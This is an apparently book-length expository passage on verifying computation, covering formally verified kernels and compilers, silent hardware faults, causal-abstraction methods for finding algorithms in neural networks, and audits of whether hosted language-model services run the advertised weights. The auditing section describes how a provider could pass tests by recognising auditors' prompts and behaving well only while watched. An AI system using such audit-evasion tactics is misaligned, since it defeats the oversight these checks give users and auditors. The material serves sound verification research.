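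seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved its C code correct against an abstract specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification permits. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. The work took around 20 person-years, nine of them spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. It uncovered 144 defects in C code that had already been through some testing. The original proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, but Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended it in 2013 to the machine code that an ordinary compiler had produced.

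CakeML is a compiler for a dialect of the language ML. Its theorem resembles CompCert's, except that the compiled program may also stop early if it runs out of memory. Ramana Kumar and colleagues, in *CakeML* (2014), also ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code. CompCert depends on a separate, unverified compiler to produce its executable. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected CakeML to Silver, a simple processor they designed and verified. The combined theorem extends from the program's source text to a circuit design in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and they ran the result on a reconfigurable chip.

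| System | Top of the proof | Bottom of the proof | Still on trust below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | C program | assembly code | assembler, linker, processor |
| seL4 in 2009 | kernel specification | C code | compiler, assembly code, start-up code, processor |
| seL4 in 2013 | kernel specification | machine code | assembly code, start-up code, processor |
| CakeML on Silver | ML program | Verilog design | tools that turn the design into hardware, the chip and its board |

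The entries in the last column get closer to the physics, but every row still has one. Even in the Silver project, the bottom layer is Verilog code. Engineers take measurements to determine whether the chip implements that code, which is the kind of question Chalmers and Scheutz disagree about.

### Errors that proofs leave behind

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues provided a good check on what the proofs achieve in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

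CompCert's bugs were in different places, though. Some were in the front end, which processes the C text and which nobody had verified at the time. Another arose when CompCert generated processor instructions. For a program that needed a lot of temporary storage, it produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits that the PowerPC processor provides for it. The proof was valid, but the formal description of the processor had left out this limit. This is the confusion of model and thing that Barwise had described. The assembler rejected the number, so no wrong program ever ran. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong code in the verified middle part. That result can't show that there are no errors, for Moore's reason, but the same tests had found many bugs in that part of the other compilers.

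Hardware can fail because its design is wrong or because a particular chip is defective, and these failures call for different remedies. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a lookup table in its design lacked some entries. Every chip with that design made the same mistakes. Chip makers pursued formal verification of arithmetic much more seriously afterwards. A proof about a design can exclude this kind of error, but not a defect in an individual chip.

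Such defects were more common than many engineers had assumed. *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few miscalculating cores (the separate processing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. These cores raise no alarm, and most of their results are correct. One of them made consistent mistakes in encryption. It could decrypt any file it had encrypted, so a test that checked the core only against itself would have missed the fault. Any other core that tried to decrypt the same file produced gibberish.

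In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook describe tracing missing files to a single processor core. The software calculated the size of each file before unpacking it, and skipped files of size zero. When it computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, the core returned 0, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. Like the hidden counter, this fault can escape testing because it appears only for particular data. A processor that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has to be correct for 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

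In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Shaobu Wang and colleagues examined more than a million processors in Alibaba's data centres and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently corrupted data. This is the largest published count that gives a precise rate. The true rate is probably higher, because the figure includes only processors whose errors the tests triggered, and some errors appear only at certain temperatures. Someone with one laptop can reasonably ignore this risk, but an operator with 100,000 processors should expect at least 36 faulty ones.

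Graphics processors have the same problem. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a language model on up to 16,000 of them, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, a count that again leaves out any errors nobody noticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared training on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn as faulty with training on healthy ones. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but some of the models still ended up with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and in some runs the training error suddenly jumped.

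An operator can catch most defects of this kind by running a calculation on two processors and comparing the results, which doubles the computation. Two Pentiums would have returned the same wrong quotient, so this comparison checks the individual chips but not the design they share. Checking the design requires a proof or a processor of a different design.

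## Whether a trained network implements a given algorithm

Running a calculation on two processors can show that both did the same arithmetic, but not which algorithm the arithmetic carried out. For most software, engineers can read the algorithm in the source code. They also know a trained neural network's program exactly, but it only multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a few simple functions. Training set the weights through many small adjustments that reduced the network's errors, so nobody wrote the algorithm that the weights may carry out.

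A network that has learned to add three digits might add the first two and then the third, might start with the last two, or might have memorised the answers to all 1,000 possible questions. Its outputs would be the same in each case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for algorithms inside networks, try to find out which description is right. They have much better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains, because they can record every value inside a network and change any of them.

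### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction precisely defines what these researchers are looking for. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which a fixed rule determines each variable's value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, the numbers its units hold during a run. The algorithm's variables include its intermediate results, such as the sum of the first two digits.

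Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard state the condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. One translation, τ, turns states of the network L into states of the algorithm H. Another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

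Run(Lᵢ) stands for all the values that the network reaches after the intervention. So if we intervene on the network and translate the result, we must get the same thing as if we translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm. For example, if we force the H circuit in the engineer's two-digit counter to a high voltage, send in a 1 and read off the digits, they must match what we find by setting H to 1 in the formal table and looking up what follows.

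The strictest version gives each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of units, which is close to Chalmers's condition for a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation by a looser version, which they believe captures the idea that implementation mirrors causal structure. This version lets researchers first rewrite the network's variables as a new set, so that several of the algorithm's variables can share the same units.

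Unlike bisimulation with only outputs observable, causal abstraction can distinguish the network that adds the first two digits from the one that memorised everything, because it specifies what must happen when someone changes an intermediate value. Like Chalmers's mapping, it also goes only from the system's states to the algorithm's, so a two-state parity circuit cannot have the four-state counter as its abstraction.

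The condition relates two mathematical models. To apply it to a network running on a chip, we also have to assume that the chip does the network's arithmetic correctly.

### Swapping a partial sum

Experimenters test the condition with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value in one run with the value it had in another run. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network calculates (a + b) + c and stores a + b in a particular place.

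In the base run, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the network outputs 6. In the source run, the inputs are 4, 5 and 6, so a + b is 9. The experimenter repeats the base run but replaces the activations at the chosen place with those from the source run. If that place stores a + b, the network should now calculate 9 + 3 and output 12.

However, an output of 12 would not show which sum the place stores. If it stored b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source run with the inputs 4, 5 and 9 distinguishes the two hypotheses.

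| What the place stores | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of runs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. For single digits there are a million pairs, so a computer could test them all, but researchers usually have to take a sample. When a task has only two possible answers, the output could match the prediction about half the time by chance.

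The score tests less than the definition requires. The definition covers every variable of the algorithm, but *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the algorithm's output after the intervention. *PLOT* (2026) adds that a method for intervening on the network is not a map from its activations to the algorithm's values. An experimenter might know how to change the partial sum without being able to read it from the activations.

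A single percentage also doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. An explanation that scores 90 per cent might fail at random or whenever the first digit is 0. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the results for individual pairs to divide the inputs into a region where an explanation works well and one where it doesn't, then look for what distinguishes them. They repeated this procedure on a small logic task and recovered a complete hypothesis from scratch.

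### From single units to directions

Early results were encouraging. Geiger and colleagues studied networks that read two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A logical algorithm can solve this by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in a tree. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, answered 88 per cent of the hardest test correctly after further training, while a simpler network answered 46 per cent. Using interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues found that BERT partly followed the tree, but they found no such structure in the simpler network.

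That method looked for variables in particular sets of units, but networks often spread one variable over many units and use the same units for several variables. Suppose two units hold 3 and 1 in the base run and 5 and 1 in the source run, and the variable is their sum. The experimenter replaces the base run's sum of 4 with the source run's 6 but keeps the base run's difference of 2, so the units must now hold 4 and 2. This is equivalent to rotating the axes and swapping one of the new coordinates.

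Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues automated the search for such rotations in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give. It found perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word implied another, as "poodle" implies "dog". But the second variable consisted of smaller parts that recorded which words were present, so a perfect score for a variable doesn't rule out a more detailed description of the same units.

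Wu and colleagues then applied a more efficient version of this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits, and they found two yes-or-no variables in the model, one for each limit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used similar interventions on Meta's Llama and concluded that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, where a programmer might use a counter that resets.

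The approach borrows an idea that Sprevak used against Chalmers. Two variables can share units, just as two radio signals can share a space, as long as someone can change one without changing the other. But once researchers allow rotations, they have to say which other ways of recombining the activations are acceptable.

### Maps that fit untrained networks

An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites a network's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter applies the map, swaps some of the new coordinates, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. A rotation is an alignment map, but the general definition of causal abstraction also permits far more complicated ones.

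An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows what a complicated map can do. The task is to decide whether the symbols match in both of two pairs or in neither. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, the answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so this is the parity task in another form. One algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second does. It answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

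Consider a circuit in which a part D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it. Another part, D₂, computes the answer from all four symbols at once and is the circuit's output. Suppose the map defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Symbols | D₁ | D₂ (output) | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 and 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
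| Source | 0, 1 and 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with B₁ from source | 0, 0 and 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the swap, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the algorithm predicts yes. The circuit outputs 1, which means yes, and it passes this test for every other pair of runs too. But changing D₁ directly doesn't affect the output. The circuit passes because the map that converts the B values back into D values does the comparison that the algorithm was supposed to explain, and puts the correct answer into D₂.

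Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible in general. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values from actual runs. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
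- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some set of activations in each layer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, a map can extract from them whatever value the algorithm needs. Because every output is reachable, the reversed map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Like the proof of Putnam's theorem about rocks, this proof relies on freedom to choose the mapping, but here the mapping must also give the right results under interventions.

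The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a network with three layers of 16 units compared pairs of items, each a list of four numbers. With rotations, the scores for two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were in earlier layers. With flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. With the most flexible maps, scores exceeded 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights.

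Sutter and colleagues also used a language task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records the order of the names. The team looked for the algorithm in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, but the flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The maps also scored perfectly on all the models when the weights were random. The largest model began to do the task about 3,000 steps into training, but one of the flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

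We therefore learn little about the network from a perfect score if the map is flexible enough. Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complicated probe can compute the variable itself, and researchers never agreed on how complicated a probe should be.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR. XOR can be calculated in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

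The team first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In a second search, they started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto parts of the network that gave a perfect score under interchange interventions. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

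Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

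These counts overstate the disagreement in some respects. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units. Removing most of a network shows what the remaining units can do by themselves, which may differ from what they do in the full network. XOR also has only four inputs, so many different intermediate results can fit all of them. When the team trained networks to calculate several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. A language model has to do far more, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in models of that size.

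Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make identical predictions, and they don't regard this as a crisis. One system can also implement several computations at once, as the three-level parity circuit does. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any of the explanations may be good enough. But a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't rule out another, which matters if, for example, the other would behave badly on inputs that nobody has tried.

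### Restricting the maps

The most obvious reply to the 2025 theorem is to allow only simple maps. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, which can only rotate, stretch and combine activations. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

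But not all networks store information this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction. A linear map would miss such variables. They knew of no similar case in a large language model at the time.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also appear to find a variable that isn't there, by combining two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and moving the activations along the other changes the output.

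As a simplified example, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, where the last digits may produce a carry. The variable *u* is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is not, but nothing in the network uses *u*. The variable *v* is normally 0, but setting it to 2 raises the answer by 10 and setting it to −2 lowers the answer by 10. A linear map can keep *u* and replace *v* with *w* = *v* − *u*.

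The base run is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, so *u* is 1 and *w* is −1. The source run is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, so *u* is −1. The experimenter replaces the base run's *u* with the source run's and leaves *w* unchanged. Converting back gives *v* = *w* + *u* = −2, and the network outputs 81. This matches the algorithm's output with the carry removed, even though the network never used *u*.

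Sutter and colleagues looked for the carry in a version of Llama with eight billion weights, which gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to find it with rotations alone. When Sutter's team added a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well. But removing those two coordinates from the network's activations lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 per cent. The network could evidently add without the variable that seemed to hold the carry.

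This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the apparent variable was spurious, because language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part. It also doesn't rule out a carry variable that Llama stores in a non-linear form. The team also invented a rule that puts "is" after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones, which no competent English speaker follows. They found a map that made a Pythia model appear to use this rule. They also proved that, under stricter assumptions, even pure rotations can produce spurious variables.

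Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap activates a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the wider problem of interventions that push a network into unusual states. What the network does in those states may be a poor guide to how it normally works. This concern is in tension with Chalmers's strong conditionals, which deliberately cover states that a system never reaches. An engineer who sets a voltage by hand knows which wire to change, but an intervention that uses an alignment map may change many activations at once, including some unrelated to the variable.

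Besides requiring a high score, researchers can therefore remove the supposed variable and see whether the network gets worse at the task. They can also check whether the direction that separates the inputs is the one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues found that these two directions could line up in a genuine example of number agreement, where "keys" requires "are", but were at right angles for the spurious variables.

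### Predicting new cases

Another reply is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this in 2025 with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. The flexible map scored low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues say their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

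This test is valuable, but its result depends on which new inputs the researcher chooses. The flexible maps had already passed a test on new sentences that reused the same names before testing with new names exposed their error. The spurious carry variable also worked on sums that the team had kept out of training, and it took a different experiment, removing the variable, to reveal the error.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their defence of causal abstraction. They accept that every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm if the maps are unrestricted, but they are still inclined to define implementation in this permissive way because a successful map gives an experimenter perfect control. Every change that the algorithm describes corresponds to a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and the experimenter can change one variable without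 disturbing the others.

But they deny that every implemented algorithm explains what a network does. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows pointing up and down. An explanation is good if it predicts such things. A map that bears no relation to how the child or the network works is unlikely to extend to arrows. In support, they cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task.

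They also mention that Sutter and colleagues found it very hard to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This was true for only one of the three algorithms tested on the pairs, the one that copied the first item and then worked out the answer. The maps for the other two were easy enough to learn.

The defence preserves a role for causal abstraction in science, but it weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm. The perfect control may come from the map, as with the waterfall that plays chess. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, the experimenter can control the output only because the map compares the pairs. The permissive definition is therefore of very little use for verifying a network, and anyone trying to do so has to establish the stronger claim about explanation. The permissive definition would also be hard to combine with computational sufficiency, because a large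 enough network that behaved like a person would implement every algorithm for behaving that way, including any that was supposed to produce a mind.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network with hand-chosen weights that compares two pairs of numbers. Two units compare the first pair. Both stay at zero if the numbers match, and one becomes positive if they don't. Two more units do the same for the second pair, and another layer combines the results. Each variable has its own units, so no rotation is necessary. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, automates this construction by translating short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

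Hand-made weights differ greatly from trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes interchange intervention training, which makes a network learn a chosen algorithm. For the adding network, an engineer would reserve certain units for a + b. Training would repeatedly swap those units' values between runs and adjust the weights whenever the output differed from the algorithm's prediction.

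This removes much of the freedom to search for a convenient map afterwards, because the engineer fixes the location of each variable in advance. It still doesn't prove that the network follows the algorithm on every input, since the training covers only a sample of swaps. The other units might also learn a separate route to the answer that the swaps don't reveal.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) used known algorithms to check what ordinary testing can reveal. The task was to determine from images of digits whether the one selected by a pointer was 5 or more. The study covered 50 networks that passed all their information through a few yes-or-no variables, so that a computer could try every permitted intervention. In 20 of them, the experimenters had chosen at random what each variable would respond to. Accuracy on new images of the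 same kind could not show what a network was responding to. In one comparison, the intended explanation gave the wrong result for 52 per cent of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

A good method should find the planted algorithm in a network built to implement it, but not in a network with random weights or a different planted algorithm. Flexible alignment maps fail this test because they also find the algorithm in networks with random weights. A method that passes is more credible on ordinary networks, but it may still fail there if they differ from networks with planted algorithms.

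### Proofs built on an explanation

Experiments with swaps can cover only a sample of cases in all but the smallest networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how a network works to prove a claim that covers every case. They worked with very small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, and aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 90 per cent of all inputs".

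One way to prove that a network outputs the largest of its input numbers is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output, a verifier might need to check only how it weighs the two numbers in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs.

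*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the verifier as a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The verifier must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a bad explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof but cannot make the bound false. This is an advantage over interchange interventions, in which a spurious variable can get a high score. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and they used the tightness of the bounds to judge how faithful their explanations were.

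The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A trained network never matches a simple explanation exactly, and the differences between its weights and the ideal ones look random. In practice these differences mostly cancel out, but the verifier has to assume they all combine in the most harmful way. The worst-case error grows through successive calculations until the bound is almost uninformative. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates for typical cases instead of guarantees.

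The networks in the study had a single layer and lacked several parts that ordinary language models have. The proofs are about weights and exact arithmetic, so they depend on the chip in the same way as the CompCert and seL4 proofs. They establish how often the network is right, not which algorithm it uses. A computer could prove the exact accuracy of such a small network without any explanation, by running it on every input. The evidence for the explanation is therefore how much it shortens the proof without weakening the bound.

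## Whether a deployed service runs the specified model

Researchers who look for an algorithm in a network can inspect a copy of its weights. Someone who uses a language model over the internet can only send prompts and read the replies. The researchers' findings help this user only if the server runs the same weights. Evidence that it does is not evidence of which algorithm the weights implement, because a service can run exactly the model it advertises without anyone knowing that algorithm.

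Providers can save money by running something other than the specified model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation), skipping layers, or reusing an earlier answer to a similar question. A service can also depart from the specification by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

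### Why the same model gives different text

A service can run the specified model and still reply differently from a trusted copy given the same prompt, so a check that the replies match would fail honest services. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible token, and the service usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The replies can differ even under greedy decoding, where the service always takes the token with the highest score.

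One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. The errors are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and every later token depends on which one the model picks.

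Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared a 7-billion-weight model's replies to mathematics problems across different computer set-ups. The replies differed for over 90 per cent of the problems with a 16-bit number format, and for 2.2 per cent with a 32-bit format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) kept the hardware the same and switched only between two 16-bit formats. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts got different replies, depending on the model and benchmark.

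Engineers can remove most of this variation by using software whose results do not depend on the batch. If the model, the software and the type of GPU are also fixed, exact comparison works. But large services often use several types of GPU, so the specification needs a tolerance, and setting it is partly a matter of judgement. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that an honest run on different software deviated from their reference about as much as a run that stored some of its intermediate results in only 8 bits. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest run would probably also accept the 8-bit one.

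### Comparing samples with a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether the service's replies, taken together, look like random draws from the reference model. The test has five steps.

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the service, and as many from a trusted copy of the weights.
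3. Measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Calculate D = S(ref, ref) + S(api, api) − 2S(ref, api), where each S is the average similarity between replies from the two sources named.
5. Draw both samples from the trusted copy many times to see how large D gets by chance, and flag the service if its D is larger than nearly all of these.

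Suppose each reply is either "yes" or "no", and S is the chance that two replies match. If the reference returns "yes" half the time and the service returns it 90% of the time, D is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service also returned "yes" half the time, D would be zero.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for quantised or watermarked versions of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and one service's outputs differed about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

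The auditor has to trust only the reference copy and needs no help from the provider. But when the test flags a service, the auditor still doesn't know the cause, which could be quantisation, a bug or another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer well-known companies' models, with the official services as the reference. One shadow API's "GPT-5" differed from the official version. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a provider always serves the model it claims to, because the test covers only the samples collected. Like the box with the hidden counter, a provider could behave well for as long as the test lasts, for example by recognising an auditor's prompts and sending only those to the real model.

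### Recomputing the reply

An auditor who knows the random numbers the service used can make a much stricter comparison. Many services choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, called a seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, the auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, adds the same noise, and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

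Suppose the auditor's scores are 5.00 for "red" and 4.80 for "blue", and the noise adds 0.10 to "red" and 0.29 to "blue". The totals are 5.10 and 5.09, so the auditor expects "red". If the service wrote "blue", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 2 would be suspicious. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs known to be honest.

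More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could separate honest runs from runs with 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When Karvonen and colleagues counted several types of GPU as honest, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the largest model. The method adds no work for the provider and requires the auditor to run one pass through the model.

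In the Activation-DiFR variant, the provider also records some of the network's activations while generating a reply, compresses them into a few numbers and sends these with the reply. The auditor recomputes the numbers from the text. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. *TOPLOC* uses a similar method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports no errors in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold missed small changes such as quantisation.

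Activations show that the specified model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could write any reply, run the model on it and send valid activations. The shared seed prevents this because it determines almost every token. Both methods require the auditor to have the weights and the full prompt, so if a company keeps its weights secret, its customers would have to rely on an auditor to whom the company gives access.

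### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the maker of the chip. The server's main processor and its GPU start in a confidential mode, which encrypts data so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 GPU accepts only verified firmware when it starts. The main processor then calculates a digest of the software loaded at launch (a short code that would change if the software did) and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a second signed report, from the GPU, and says that the GPU releases the session keys only after the reports pass. A customer who checks the signatures and recognises the digest can then send an encrypted prompt.

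The digest is useful only if someone has examined the software it belongs to, because the report would be just as valid if that software contained a hidden counter. The digest also covers only what was loaded at launch. If the program reads the weights from a disk afterwards, it has to check their digest itself for the report to establish which weights it used.

Attestation has no statistical error rate, since a signature is either valid or not, but the guarantee fails if someone steals a signing key or finds a security flaw in the firmware. The protection also depends on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the links between GPUs, but the newer Blackwell generation does. The main sources of delay on the H100 are encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU and a short wait whenever the GPU starts a new piece of work. The service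 still runs the model in the ordinary way, so this approach can handle useful models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) served models with 7 and 30 billion weights on a single protected GPU.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can convince a customer that a reply follows from certain weights without trusting either the provider or a chip maker. It is a zero-knowledge proof if the customer learns nothing else, such as the weights themselves. The parity machine shows the principle. Write 0 for Even and 1 for Odd, and let sₜ be the state after input xₜ. Every step must satisfy

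sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2sₜ₋₁xₜ.

For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the states 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 satisfy all four equations. A proof for a language model uses the same idea with billions of equations.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that it cannot later match to different weights.
2. It writes down every intermediate value of the calculation and commits to this record too.
3. Each step of the calculation becomes an equation. If the record is false, at least one equation has an error that is not zero.
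4. A formula derives random-looking numbers from the commitments, so the provider cannot choose them. Each error is multiplied by one of these numbers and the results are added up. If any error is not zero, the total is almost certainly not zero either.
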